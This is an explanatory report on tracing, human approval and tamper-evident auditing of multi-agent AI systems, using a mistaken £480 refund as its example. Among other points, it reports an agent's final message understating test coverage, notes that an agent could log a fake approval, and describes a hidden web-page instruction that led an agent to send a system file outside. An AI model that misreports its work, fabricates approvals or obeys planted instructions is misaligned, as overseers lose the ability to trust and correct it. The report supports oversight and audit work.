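AutoGen agents work by exchanging messages and don't need a fixed graph. *Interactive Debugging and Steering of Multi-Agent AI Systems* (Epperson, Fourney and colleagues, 2025) describes the design. Each agent is Python code with instructions for handling different types of message. A central runtime keeps the messages in a queue and delivers them in turn, either to one agent or to all. An agent that receives a message may call a model, use a tool, update its own state and send a reply. Since every message goes through the queue, a person who controls it could hold the coordinator's request for £480 before the payments agent receives it.

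Microsoft no longer adds features to AutoGen. The data company Atlan dates the last feature release to 30 September 2025 and the announcement of "maintenance mode" to 2 October. According to VentureBeat, Microsoft promised at the time to keep providing bug fixes and security patches. The notice in the AutoGen repository now describes the project as community managed and directs new users to its successor, Microsoft Agent Framework.

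Agent Framework reached version 1.0 on 3 April 2026, when Microsoft (2026) declared it ready for live use and committed to long-term support. It combines AutoGen with Semantic Kernel, another Microsoft toolkit. It resembles LangGraph more than AutoGen did because it has a graph-based workflow engine with checkpoints, but developers can still use AutoGen's patterns, such as group chats and hand-offs between agents. All of these patterns allow approvals and pauses. DevUI, a local viewer that shows messages and tool calls as they happen, was still a preview feature in April.

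The shop could add its approval step in two ways. The first is to mark the refund tool with `approval_mode="always_require"`. According to Microsoft, the program that called the agent then has to get an answer from a person and pass it back in a new agent run. Because the rule is attached to the tool, it applies to any agent that tries to send a refund. (LangGraph developers can do much the same by putting `interrupt()` inside the tool.) The second way is to use a step in an Agent Framework workflow, which Microsoft says can send a request to a person and wait before the next step begins.

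The framework also produces OpenTelemetry spans for agents, model calls and tool calls. Microsoft's *Observability* says these are off by default, while a guide from the monitoring company Openlayer says they are on, so users should check their own version. As with OpenTelemetry's own conventions, developers must opt in to record content, and Microsoft recommends doing so only in development and testing. A shop that follows this advice could show the approver £48 and £480 without recording either figure in its trace. For an auditor to see later what the employee knew, the shop would need to keep the approval request and the answer in a separate, protected record.

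### AGDebugger: rewinding a team of agents

Epperson and colleagues, most of them at Microsoft, built a tool called AGDebugger on top of AutoGen to find out whether people can use this control. They first interviewed five Microsoft developers who had worked with AutoGen. The developers typically saved a whole run as one text file and read through 50 to 100 or more long messages to find where it went wrong. They had no way to pause a run and change a message. After each change to an agent's instructions, they had to restart the run, and the same error might not recur.

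AGDebugger shows the message queue and lets the user deliver messages one at a time. It saves the state of every agent before each message, so the user can go back to any message, edit it and let the agents continue from there. A diagram shows the original run and each new branch side by side. The saved states are approximate. For a web-browsing agent, the tool records the page address and the position on the page, but not the browser's full state.

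The researchers used two questions that a team of five agents consistently got wrong. One was how many at bats a baseball player had in 1977. The agents had exchanged 71 messages on that question and 90 on the other.

In the first part of the study, six people looked for the errors in both runs. Each used AGDebugger for one run and a simpler version, without editing or the diagram, for the other. Five preferred AGDebugger, but participants described the errors equally well with both versions. They spent about ten of their fifteen minutes reading before they tried an edit, so being able to rewind did little to shorten the search for errors. A later section covers programs that automate this search.

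In the second part, eight other people received a list of the known errors and had 30 minutes to steer one run to the correct answer. They made 24 edits:

- 14 made an instruction more specific, for example by telling the web agent to sort a table before reading the first row
- 5 removed part of an instruction to make it simpler
- 5 changed the plan, for example by suggesting code instead of a web search

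Only two of the eight participants got the agents to the exact answer, and both had edited messages near the beginning of the run. Later edits often had little visible effect, perhaps because all the earlier messages were still in the agents' context. Participants couldn't always tell whether an edit had failed or the model had responded differently this time. Some gave the web agent several tasks at once, but it could handle only one per instruction. Nobody changed an agent's configuration, and participants' comments suggested they were afraid of breaking something they didn't understand.

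The participants still rated the ability to go back and edit at 4.9 out of 5. It helped them test ideas about why the agents failed, which is different from rescuing a run. Rescue might be even harder for a supervisor at the shop, because the participants were researchers and graduate students who had experience with language models and knew which answer they were aiming for. But they had only half an hour, and the models of early 2025 were much weaker than today's.

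### CrewAI and the OpenAI Agents SDK

CrewAI organises agents into a "crew" with roles and tasks. The OpenAI Agents SDK is a toolkit for building agents that use tools and hand work to each other. The table lists established features of the open-source packages, and newer releases may have added others.

| | CrewAI | OpenAI Agents SDK |
|---|---|---|
| Licence | MIT | MIT |
| Built-in tracing | Yes, once the developer turns it on | Yes, on by default |
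| Where traces go by default | CrewAI's hosted platform | OpenAI's dashboard |
| Pause and approval | A person can review the result of a task | A tool can require approval before it runs |
| Replay | Reruns the latest run from a chosen task | Saves a paused run and resumes it later |

The pause features work differently. CrewAI's review of a task comes after the agent has done the work, so the payments agent would already have made the payment. To review a refund before it is paid, the shop would need a separate task for preparing the refund, with the review attached to that task. With the OpenAI toolkit, the shop should decide before its first live run whether to allow customers' messages to go to OpenAI's dashboard, since the default traces normally include them.

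### When approval becomes a habit

An approval step works only if the approver reads the request. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, originally asked for permission before it ran a command or changed a file. People who see many requests tend to stop paying close attention, a problem that Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls approval fatigue.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports the largest test. The company hired 1,053 testers for a coding study without telling them what it was measuring. At one point in each session, a permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. An automated classifier blocked 89% of the same commands.

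Anthropic was testing its own product. The testers had none of their own files at risk, so they may have been less careful than usual. Fatigue could explain the decline over a session, but it can explain only part of the problem, because more than four in five testers approved the command even early on.

Unclear prompts may explain some of the rest. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files. In 80 of them the user had switched to automatic approval, and in 31 the prompt gave too little information. A prompt to run `python3 setup.py`, for instance, looks routine but doesn't show what the script will do. Software practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described clicking through familiar prompts and sometimes skipping the review when short of time.

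More approval steps can therefore make a system less safe. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) compares a reviewer who gets five requests with one who gets hundreds and approves a malicious action near the end out of habit. It proposes treating human attention as a limited budget. Attackers could exploit this habit by flooding a reviewer with requests. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites work at Google DeepMind on this risk.

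The obvious remedy is to ask a person only about risky actions. The shop could hold refunds above £200, or any refund that differs from the price in the order record. The second rule is better because it would catch a £20 item refunded at £180, and an ordinary program can apply it without a model or a person.

General rules that users write for themselves have worked less well. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, asked 113 people without a software background to supervise a simulated assistant. Seven of its 18 actions went beyond what the user had requested, such as buying travel insurance or reading private messages. People who were asked to approve each action blocked 59.6% of the excessive ones. Others first set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action. They saw an average of 10.9 prompts instead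 of 18, but blocked only about 40% of the excessive actions. They had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, and they usually said yes when the assistant asked.

Fewer prompts didn't make the participants more careful. But the study took about eleven minutes, which is too short to show what happens after hundreds of requests. Some participants may also have been glad to have the insurance.

A model can flag the actions that need attention, as Anthropic's classifier now does by default for many Claude Code users. Willison, a software developer, agrees that this is better than constant prompts but points out that the classifier still let through 11% of the dangerous commands. Anthropic itself advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems.

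Batching replaces many small decisions with one larger one. Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans it proposes but only 3% of individual permission requests. This suggests they read plans more closely, although they may reject a plan because they want something different rather than because they spotted a danger. The shop could show an employee twenty refunds in a list, with the price paid beside each amount, so that a £480 refund on a £48 purchase would stand out. LangGraph can return separate answers to several waiting requests in one step. However, an "approve all" button might bring back the habit of approving requests without checking them.

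Reviewing actions afterward avoids interruptions, but it comes too late for actions that nobody can undo, as in the earlier experiment with office tasks. *Let the Agent Do It?* recommends that permission prompts show whether an action is recoverable. The shop could use the same distinction to decide when to ask. It might pay small refunds at once and check them the next morning, but hold any payment it couldn't afford to lose.

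The shop can also check its approvers. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) suggests monitoring for low-quality approvals and assigning approvals to people who don't gain from granting them. An employee who approves every refund within two seconds is probably not reading the requests, and a bonus for refunds closed per hour would encourage employees to skip the reading.

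## Langfuse, Phoenix and MLflow: open-source platforms for storing and reading traces

A trace platform receives spans from running agents, stores them, and lets people search, read and mark them. Someone can use it to find one bad refund among last month's thousands. An orchestration framework can pause a refund but doesn't help much with this kind of search. Langfuse, Arize's Phoenix and MLflow are trace platforms that a company can run on its own servers. MLflow began as a tool for tracking machine-learning experiments and added agent traces later.

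### From the agent to the database

Langfuse's client library uses OpenTelemetry to send the refund run's spans to a web server. The server saves the raw data as files and puts a reference to them in a queue. According to Langfuse, a separate worker program takes the reference from the queue, processes the data and writes it to ClickHouse, a database designed for searching very large tables. The queue lets the server keep accepting spans when the worker falls behind.

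Langfuse calls each stored step an observation and gives it one of ten types. In the refund run, the three agent spans have the type "agent", the order lookup and the payment have the type "tool", and the two model calls have the type "generation". Guardrail checks have their own type, so an auditor can list every one that failed.

Langfuse's older libraries sent separate events when a step (an "observation") started, ended or later changed, so the database could hold several versions of it. A project that uses only OpenTelemetry writes each observation once, as a row that Langfuse calls "immutable" and doesn't update. Someone who controls the database could still delete or replace the row. A later section covers records that reveal such changes.

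Phoenix also accepts OpenTelemetry data. Since May 2026 it has converted OpenTelemetry's names for AI operations into OpenInference names on arrival, according to Arize. Some of the translation losses described earlier can therefore happen inside Phoenix, even if the agents used OpenTelemetry's standard names.

### Finding the bad refund

Langfuse shows a trace as a tree and can also draw it as a graph. *AI Agent Observability, Tracing & Evaluation with Langfuse* (Maierhöfer, 2026) describes two versions of the graph, which is still in beta. The default merges all calls with the same name into one node with a counter. The expanded version gives every call its own node, in the order they ran. If the coordinator had asked the records agent for the price three times and only the second answer had been wrong, the default graph would show one node for all three calls, and an engineer would need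 the expanded graph to find the bad one.

Langfuse infers the graph's arrows from the timing and nesting of the steps. An arrow from the records agent to the payments agent means that the payments agent ran after the records agent. It doesn't show that the £480 passed between them, and neither do the tree's parent links.

Some teams report traces with hundreds of thousands of observations, too many to read as a tree or a graph, so Langfuse also has a full-text search and a table with a row for every step. Searching for "7731" would find every run that mentioned the order, if the shop recorded content. A filter on tool calls could list every run that sent a refund. Maierhöfer also suggests filtering for steps with 30 or more tool calls but only one available tool, which may reveal an agent stuck in a loop.

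In August, Arize (2026) added the ability for Phoenix's filters to also refer to a span's parent, children and siblings. The records agent and the payments agent are siblings in the refund tree, so an engineer could search for other payments that had a records agent as a sibling.

### Scores, alerts and exports

A score is a judgement attached to a trace or one of its steps. In Langfuse, it can come from a human reviewer, user feedback, code or a language model acting as a judge. Maierhöfer recommends reading traces by hand before automating anything. He also recommends scoring them as pass or fail instead of from 1 to 5, because a team then has to decide exactly what counts as a failure.

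A model judge can catch an error only if the data it is given shows it. Langfuse recommends that judges assess single observations and has deprecated judges for whole traces, according to its comparison of its product with Arize's. In the refund run, span 4 has "paid £48" in its input and "price paid: £480" in its output, so a judge that reads it would probably catch the error, but span 7 shows only a successful £480 payment. The shop could make the refund tool take the order price as a second input, so that both figures are in the same observation and a line of code can compare them.

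Since October, Phoenix has shown scores under each row of the trace tree, with the worst first, so a reader can spot a failed check without opening any spans. MLflow can adjust its model judges to agree more closely with human reviewers.

Langfuse can send an alert when a measurement, such as the average cost of a run or an evaluation score, leaves its expected range. Averages are poor at catching single mistakes. If the shop sent 2,000 refunds averaging £40, paying £480 instead of £48 on one of them would raise the average by 22p. An alert on a pass-or-fail check of each refund would work better, although it would still arrive after the payment.

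An auditor may want a copy of the traces outside the operator's platform. Phoenix users can download traces in OpenTelemetry's JSON format, and self-hosted Langfuse can copy its data to file storage on a schedule. These exports can also feed evaluation tools. When a company changes platforms, its old traces usually stay on the previous one until they expire, as Langfuse says of customers who switch from Arize. An audit of last year's refunds might therefore depend on a system the shop no longer uses.

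### The platforms compared

The table describes the platforms as of December 2026. Its details for MLflow and for LangSmith, LangChain's closed commercial platform, come mainly from MLflow's *Top 5 Agent Observability Tools in 2026*, a promotional comparison from June. The table lists only long-established features for AgentOps and Opik, two other platforms, and newer releases may have added more.

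| Platform | Licence | Owner | Self-hosting | Formats accepted | Multi-agent view | Evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Langfuse | MIT, except enterprise modules | ClickHouse, since January 2026 | Free; needs several services, including ClickHouse | OpenTelemetry, OpenInference | Tree and graph (beta) | Human review, code checks, model judges |
| Phoenix | Elastic License 2.0 | Arize, part of Dynatrace since October 2026 | Free; one container | OpenTelemetry, OpenInference, uploaded agent runs in the ATIF format | Tree with scores on each row | Human review, code checks, model judges |
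| MLflow | Apache 2.0 | Linux Foundation project | Free; a server, a database and file storage | OpenTelemetry | Tree | Model judges, including for whole conversations |
| AgentOps | MIT (client library) | AgentOps | Possible; hosted by default | Own library, built on OpenTelemetry | Session replay on a timeline | Limited; mostly replay, costs and errors |
| Opik | Apache 2.0 | Comet | Free | Own library, OpenTelemetry | Tree | Code checks, model judges |
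| LangSmith | Proprietary | LangChain | Enterprise contracts only | LangChain's own, OpenTelemetry | Tree and graph | Human review, automated evaluation |

The MIT and Apache 2.0 licences meet the Open Source Initiative's definition of open source. Phoenix's Elastic License does not, because it forbids anyone to offer the software to others as a hosted service, though Arize calls Phoenix "a fully open-source platform". The restriction hardly affects a company that traces its own agents, since it can read, change and run the code for free, but it would affect an audit firm that wanted to sell its clients a hosted copy.

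Langfuse's free version covers tracing and evaluation. Self-hosters need a paid licence for audit logs (which record what people did in the platform), automatic retention policies and per-project permissions. The shop could store its refund traces for free, but it might need a licence to keep a record of who deleted a trace.

The companies' claims about rival products need checking. MLflow lists single sign-on (logging in with a company account) as a paid Langfuse feature, but Langfuse says its free self-hosted version includes it.

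### How sampling loses evidence

Langfuse's *Sampling* states that Langfuse's libraries keep every trace by default, and Uptrace's *OpenTelemetry Sampling* says the same of OpenTelemetry's own software. Operators who want to store less can keep a random share of traces. If they keep 10% of runs, a fault that occurs in only one run has a 90% chance of not being recorded.

Repeated faults are easier to catch. If a fault occurs in *n* runs, the chance that the sample contains none of them is 0.9ⁿ. This chance is 35% for ten faulty runs and falls below 5% only at 29. A random sample is therefore good enough for estimating how often the records agent misreads prices, but not for settling a dispute over a particular refund.

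Sampling is harder in multi-agent systems because the agents may run on different servers. OpenTelemetry's *Sampling* describes a method that uses the trace identifier to decide which runs to keep, so that every server keeps the same ones. If the shop's three agents each independently kept a random 10% of runs instead, only one run in a thousand would leave a complete trace, while 27% would leave at least a fragment. MLflow's *Sampling Strategies for Distributed Systems Observability* warns that "we sample 10%" can easily turn into three different implementations on three services.

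At Langfuse's list prices, 500,000 traces a month, each with ten steps and one score, cost $621, or about an eighth of a cent per trace. The shop lost £432 on one refund, so it has little reason to save money by discarding refund traces. Cost matters more for very large runs, since a single trace with 100,000 steps costs about $6 to $8.

### Choosing after the run ends

With tail sampling, the Collector can keep every run that fails with a visible error or takes unusually long. But OpenObserve, a monitoring company, points out that the Collector has to hold all unfinished traces in memory, and if it crashes, the operator loses them, including those it was meant to save. Agents that work for hours probably make this problem worse, because their traces stay in memory longer.

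According to OpenObserve, most teams combine the methods. They discard some runs at random at the start, apply rules for errors and delays to the rest, and keep everything on critical routes. The random step removes much of the rules' benefit for rare faults, because discarding 90% of runs, for example, also discards 90% of the one-off faults before the rules are applied.

Rules that keep traces with errors or delays would miss the £480 refund, so a better rule for the shop is to keep every trace that contains a payment. The shop then only has to predict which actions someone might later question, not what will go wrong. It would have to apply this rule after the run, because a customer's first message may not show whether the run will end in a refund.

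The shop could also store every run for a short time, score it, and keep the suspicious ones longer. In Phoenix, each project can have its own retention policy, and an operator can move traces from one project to another. The shop could let ordinary runs expire after a month and move runs that issued large refunds or failed a check to a project that keeps them for years.

### How long to keep traces

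How long a hosted platform keeps traces depends largely on the price plan. Langfuse keeps them for 30 days on its free plan, 90 days on the cheapest paid plan and three years on the plans above that. Arize's commercial platform, AX, keeps them for 15 days on the free plan and 30 on the standard paid one. LangSmith's free plan keeps them for 14 days, and customers can pay to extend this to 400. If a customer complained after six weeks, a shop on any of these free plans would no longer have the trace. Companies that host a platform themselves can keep traces for as long as they like, but the longer they keep customers' messages, the more a thief could steal. Some companies must also keep logs for a minimum period by law, as a later section explains.

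### What to hide

Redaction means removing sensitive text from a trace, preferably before the trace leaves the agent's own software. Langfuse's libraries can mask chosen text. Phoenix users can hide whole inputs and outputs through OpenInference's settings, but that would also hide the mistake. The shop should instead mask names, card numbers and passwords but keep order numbers and amounts.

A program can recognise a card number by its format but is less likely to detect an illness that a customer mentions in a complaint. In September 2026, Phoenix added an evaluator that checks conversations, including their tool calls and retrieved documents, for personal data. The shop can use it to find personal data that its masks miss, although that data may already be in the database by then.

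Masking too much is also risky because nobody can recover text that the software removed before sending the trace. The shop should try its masking rules on test runs and check that a reader can still find the mistake.

### Who can read the store

A trace store brings together customers' messages, the agents' instructions, the contents of internal databases and sometimes a password or access key that an agent used in a tool call. An intruder might learn more from it than from any single system the agents use.

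Until October 2026, a newly installed copy of Phoenix didn't require a login because, as Arize explained in its documentation, new users might only be trying the software or might run it on a private network. If a company exposed such a copy to the internet, anyone who found the address could read the traces. Version 21, released on 30 October according to the package listing by Arize (2026), accepts connections only from the same computer by default. Phoenix now requires a login if the operator opens it to a network, which includes running it in a Docker container.

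Older copies of Phoenix stay accessible without a login until someone upgrades them or turns the login on. Once the login is on, Phoenix rejects traces from agents that have no access key, so an operator who forgot the keys could stop recording. Arize recommended scheduling some downtime for the change.

Even when login is enabled, Phoenix's lowest role, "viewer", can read every trace in the installation. An outside developer who only needs to fix the shop's product search could also read the refund conversations. A company that wants to keep the two sets of traces separate has to run two copies of Phoenix.

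Langfuse's security guide describes the platform's defaults as safe but leaves some choices to the operator, such as whether to restrict who can sign up. Login has long been optional on MLflow's free server, so operators should check that setting before they open the server to a network.

Self-hosting keeps traces away from the platform's maker. According to Arize's *Privacy*, Phoenix sends Arize no trace data, although it now reports page views and clicks unless the operator opts out. But if the shop uses an outside company's model as a judge, that company receives whatever part of the trace the model assesses. To avoid this, the shop would have to run the judge on its own servers too.

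### LEDGER: from a claim to its evidence

Even with a complete trace, a reviewer may not be able to tell whether to believe the result. Kim, Miao and Liu (2026) argue in *LEDGER* that making events visible does not by itself make them auditable. A reviewer usually starts from a claim, such as "the price paid was £480", and asks what supports it, where that evidence came from and whether anything checked it. A trace arranges events by time and parent, so the reviewer must work out these connections by hand, which takes longer as runs grow.

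LEDGER, published in August 2026, runs alongside a coding agent and turns its session into a graph with three layers.

- Trace records are the messages, tool calls and results, copied from the session with links back to the original.
- Evidence nodes group records that belong together, such as a command and its output. Files, tables and plots get nodes of their own.
- Workflow nodes group the evidence into phases, such as inspecting data, doing the work, checking it and making a claim.

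Labelled links connect the nodes. A command "uses" one file and "produces" another, a test "checks" a change, and a result "supports" a claim. The reviewer can start at the final claim, follow the links back and open the original records.

Ordinary code produces the bottom layer. A language model builds the other two and chooses the links, so those parts are interpretations and may be wrong. Kim and colleagues therefore keep the original records visible and call the graph an aid to auditing, not a source of truth.

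LEDGER was tried on two sessions of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. In one, Codex cleaned hourly air-quality measurements and reported how pollution varied over the day. Its first script crashed because a software package was missing. LEDGER's graph linked the crash to the repair and the successful rerun. It also linked the reported pattern to the tables and plot that supported it.

In the other session, Codex added a function to NetworkX, a Python library, to find the shortest path that visits given points in order. The first version passed its tests. Codex then checked how the library handles missing points, added a safeguard and tested it. In its final message, Codex reported one passing test run, but the graph showed two, each covering different behaviour. A reviewer could therefore see from the graph how much of the function the tests had covered, which the message didn't make clear.

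These examples show that the method can work, but not that it improves audits. Kim and colleagues report no experiment comparing how people look for errors with and without the graph. They didn't plant a false claim to see whether the graph would expose it, and they leave it to future work to test whether LEDGER would build the same graph twice from the same session. Both examples also follow a single Codex session, not a team of agents that pass results to one another.

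The refund run would be a harder test. The order lookup is the only evidence about the price, so the model that builds the graph might link it to the claim of £480 and label the link "supports". A reviewer who opened the lookup would see £48 and know the label was wrong, but one who relied on the label would approve the refund.

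## AgentSight and signed agent records: showing that a trace is complete and unaltered

Opening the order lookup settles the dispute only if the stored copy is reliable. An auditor who doubts the shop must check three things, and evidence about one doesn't settle the others.

| Question | What could be wrong in the refund example | What can help |
|---|---|---|
| Did the system record everything? | The log has no entry for a second payment | A record made outside the agents' own software |
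| Did anyone change the record later? | Someone has changed "paid £48" to "paid £480" | A hash chain whose latest hash is in someone else's hands |
| Does the record describe what really happened? | The log holds "price paid: £480", exactly as the agent wrote it | Comparison with the order database and the bank's ledger |

In *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, Zhao (2026) borrows part of this division from financial auditing. Auditors test separately whether the books contain every transaction and whether the recorded transactions took place.

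### Recording from the operating system

Instrumentation covers only what an agent's software reports. If an agent writes a script and runs it, the trace may show one successful tool call and nothing about what the script did. *AgentSight* (Zheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that records at the operating system boundary instead. It uses eBPF, a Linux feature that runs small, pre-checked programs inside the kernel, the core of the operating system. Every program goes through the kernel to open a file, start another program or use the network, so AgentSight can record these actions even if the agent framework doesn't report them.

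AgentSight collects two streams of data. One consists of the prompts and answers that pass between the agent and its model, which AgentSight copies as readable text from the agent's encryption library. The other consists of system activity, such as new processes, opened files and network connections. Three clues connect them:

- **Process lineage.** AgentSight keeps a tree of which process started which, so it can trace a script's actions back to the agent that launched it.
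- **Timing.** It looks for actions that follow a model's answer within a window of 100 to 500 milliseconds.
- **Arguments.** It checks whether a file name, web address or command in the answer also appears in the action.

For example, a model might output "run `test_refunds.py`", and a fifth of a second later a process that the agent started might open a file of that name. The process's origin, the timing and the file name would all suggest that the model's output led to the file being opened. A second language model can read the linked events and describe anything that looks suspicious.

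If the shop ran all its agents on one Linux server, AgentSight could capture both the "paid £48" that the model received and the "£480" it wrote, even if the shop had turned off content recording in its OpenTelemetry traces. This helps the auditor, but it also means turning off content recording no longer keeps customers' messages out of storage.

Zheng and colleagues measured how much AgentSight slowed Claude Code on three tasks, running each task three times with AgentSight and three times without it.

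| Task | Without AgentSight | With AgentSight | Overhead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Understanding a code repository | 127.98 s | 132.33 s | 3.4% |
| Writing code | 22.54 s | 23.64 s | 4.9% |
| Compiling a repository | 92.40 s | 92.72 s | 0.4% |

The average increase in running time was 2.9%. With so few runs, some of these differences may be due to chance, since a model's response time can easily vary by a second. The project's documentation, eunomia-bpf's *agentsight 1.0.29*, reports "less than 3% CPU overhead", but the paper measured running time, and two of the three tasks exceeded 3%.

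Zheng and colleagues also watched six coding agents work on one project. AgentSight's 3,153 linked events showed that some agents kept retrying because others had locked the files they needed. Each agent's own transcript might show only a slow step. In another test, a hidden instruction on a web page led an agent to send a system file to an outside server. AgentSight condensed 521 events into 37, and the second model identified the attack. These cases show that the method can work, but Zheng and colleagues don't measure how often it links events incorrectly. Errors seem more likely when several agents act within the same half-second.

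### What AgentSight cannot record

AgentSight monitors only the machine it runs on. If the payments agent runs on its vendor's server, AgentSight on the shop's machine can show that the coordinator contacted that server, but not what happened there.

Recording with eBPF also requires Linux and administrator rights. Without them, according to eunomia-bpf, several of AgentSight's commands rely on session files written by the agents' own software. AgentSight also uses such files for Cursor, an AI code editor. A record from those files is not independent of the agent, so an auditor should ask which source the shop used.

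Agents can also affect each other through files, long after the first agent has finished. The AgentSight paper doesn't specify how to follow information from a file to an unrelated program that reads it later. To do this, Cui, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Agent-Warden*, built an eBPF recorder that marks each file an agent's process writes and each process that reads a marked file. If the shop's shared notebook were a file, these marks would connect Monday's note of "£480" to Tuesday's payment. They would show that Tuesday's process read the notebook, but not that it used that figure. Agent-Warden slowed the tested workloads by 0.2% to 3.5%.

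Both tools depend on the machine's administrator. Cui and colleagues assume that the kernel and the program that loads their recorder are trustworthy. AgentSight saves its sessions in a database file on the same machine, so an auditor still needs a way to detect later changes.

### A hash chain for the refund

A tamper-evident log lets a reader detect changes, though it doesn't prevent them. It relies on a hash function, which turns any text into a short, fixed-length code called a hash. The same text always gives the same hash, and changing a single character gives a completely different one. Nobody knows a practical way to find two texts with the same hash when the function is a good one, such as SHA-256.

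In a hash chain, each event's hash also depends on the hash before it:

`h_i = H(h_{i-1} || e_i)`

Here `e_i` is event number *i*, `h_i` is its hash, `H` is the hash function, and `||` joins two pieces of text end to end. The chain begins with an agreed starting value, `h_0`.

Suppose the shop chains four events from the refund. Later, someone changes the price in the first event from £48 to £480, which makes the refund look correct. The hashes in this table are invented and much shorter than real ones.

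| Event | Stored hash | Hash recomputed after the change |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Order lookup returns "kettle, paid £48" (now "£480") | 3fa1 | c07e |
| 2. Records agent answers "price paid: £480" | 91bd | 5d22 |
| 3. Coordinator asks for a refund of £480 | 0e6c | a8f4 |
| 4. Refund tool sends £480 | d752 | 16b9 |

An auditor who recomputes the first hash gets c07e instead of 3fa1, which exposes the change. Replacing the stored 3fa1 with c07e doesn't hide it, because the system calculated the second hash, 91bd, from 3fa1, so the second hash no longer matches. Correcting the second hash causes a mismatch in the third, and so on to the end of the chain.

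However, someone who controls the whole log can recompute all four hashes. The new chain is consistent and ends in 16b9, so only someone who already holds the old final hash, d752, can tell that the log has changed. So someone outside the shop must hold the latest hash. *aiAuthZ* (2026), a system that decides whether agents may use a tool, makes its latest hash available so that operators can store it elsewhere. A second log at the shop isn't enough. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) points out that if the operator also runs the append-only log, the auditor still has to trust the operator.

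The shop could send its latest hash to its auditor or to a public timestamping service every hour. The recipient wouldn't need to see any customer's messages. But the hash protects events only once the shop has sent it, so for large payments an hour may be too long.

Removing an entry breaks a hash chain, which could make it hard to delete personal data. *aiAuthZ* calculates each row's hash from a hash of the message instead of the message itself, so the operator can erase old messages and the chain still verifies. An auditor could then confirm that the system allowed a refund on a certain day, but could no longer read the £48 figure.

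### Merkle trees and Microsoft's audit specification

To check one event against the final hash of a chain, an auditor needs all the events that follow it. A Merkle tree makes this check much shorter. For the refund, the system would build one as follows:

1. Hash the four events separately to get *a*, *b*, *c* and *d*.
2. Join the hashes in pairs and hash each pair, so that *p* = H(*a* || *b*) and *q* = H(*c* || *d*).
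3. Join and hash these two results to get the root, H(*p* || *q*).

Suppose the bank holds the root and wants proof that the log contains event 4, the payment. The shop sends only that event, *c* and *p*, so the bank never sees the other three events. The bank hashes the event to get *d*, combines *c* and *d* to get *q*, combines *p* and *q*, and compares the result with its root.

Doubling the log adds only one hash to the proof. *Right to History* (2026) cites a design that needs only a 3 KB proof for a log of 80 million events. It also describes Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs for the certificates that identify websites. These logs can prove that a newer version contains everything in an older one, which makes it hard for an operator to show different histories to different auditors.

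Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit, a set of programs for enforcing and recording rules about agents' actions, combines a hash chain with a Merkle tree. The *AGT Audit and Compliance Specification*, a version 1.0 draft, lists the fields that go into each hash, including the time, the agent, the action, its outcome and the previous entry's hash. A verification function recomputes every hash in order and reports an error if one doesn't match. The hashes also form the bottom row of the Merkle tree, so the shop can prove that a single entry belongs to the log.

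The hash does not yet cover some optional fields, including the approver's identity and the version of the policy that applied. Microsoft tells auditors not to rely on these fields for detecting changes and plans to add them to the hash in version 1.1. Until then, the shop could repeat the approver's name in the entry's general data field, which the hash covers.

The specification also describes a summary of each session that an outside party could hold. But the public preview it documents stores this summary only locally, so the shop would have to arrange for someone else to keep a copy.

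The draft requires the toolkit to record every relevant action, but it also forbids recording from delaying the agents' work. If too many events are waiting for export, the toolkit discards the oldest and counts how many it has lost. Auditors should ask for that count. The toolkit's "completeness score" is the share of five required fields, such as the agent's identity, that the toolkit could fill in when it reconstructed a decision, so even a perfect score doesn't rule out missing events.

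A team of agents may send its events to several collectors. Microsoft requires the collectors to maintain a single chain but leaves the method to the developer. The chain shows the order in which the collectors added entries, which may differ from the order in which the agents acted.

### Verified logs with missing events

*Agent Flight Recorder* (2026), another tamper-evident log for agents, explicitly excludes completeness from its goals. It protects the events that reach the recorder but doesn't guarantee that every event does. By contrast, *Mandato* (2026), which checks agents' actions against signed permissions, states that an auditor can verify "completeness and integrity without trusting the operator". This can be true of the decisions that *Mandato* records, but not of actions that never reach it.

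Zhao proves a general version of this limit. Applied to the shop, the argument uses two possible histories of March. The agents' log is the same in both and shows three refunds, all approved, but in one history the agents also made a fourth, unapproved refund that isn't in the log. No check that uses only the log can determine which history is true. Signatures and a hash held by the auditor don't help, because they are also the same in both histories.

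The auditor therefore needs a record that the shop's agents didn't write. In Zhao's made-up teaching example, a firm's signed email log passes every check and lists three messages, but the mail gateway recorded four. The auditor still can't conclude that the agent sent the fourth, because a person may have used the same account. Zhao recommends reporting such a case as "undecidable" and naming the record that would settle it.

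Disproving a claim takes less evidence than supporting it. Suppose the shop states that an employee approves every refund. An auditor can disprove this by finding one agent-made refund in the bank's ledger that has no match in a complete list of approvals. To support it, the auditor needs a full list of payments and a matching approval for each one, showing the exact amount if the policy requires approval of it. The approvals should come from a system the agents don't control, such as the shop's staff website, because an agent could log "employee clicked yes" when no employee did.

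*Hearsay* (2026) tested whether a separate record could expose errors in an agent's log. Its ledger runs outside the software that operates the agent and records every request to the model and every reply. A program then compares the ledger with the software's own log. Entries found only in the ledger were omitted from the log, and entries found only in the log were invented or rewritten. According to Zhao, the ledger exposed all 28 planted errors, while a hash chain over the software's log flagged none. The chain missed them because it protects whatever the software writes, whether or not it is true. Simply giving readers the ledger didn't improve their answers, so the automatic comparison matters as much as the ledger itself.

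The service that receives an agent's action can also provide evidence of it. *Notarized Agents* (2026) proposes that this service sign a receipt for each action, so the bank would issue one for the £480. However, an agent's owner who finds no receipts can't tell whether the agent did nothing or dealt with services that don't issue them.

### A common format for several organisations

The shop, the payments vendor and the bank may all keep their records in different formats. Birkholz, Heldt and Steele (2026), in *Verifiable Agent Conversation Records*, propose a common one through the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops internet standards. Each record has an identifier and a session, which names the model and its provider and contains a list of entries. There are five types of entry:

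- messages to and from the agent
- tool calls, with the tool's name and input
- tool results
- reasoning, if the agent makes it available
- system events, such as a change of permissions

In the refund run, the order lookup would be a tool call with the input "order 7731", and "kettle, paid £48" would be its result. An optional call identifier links the call to its result.

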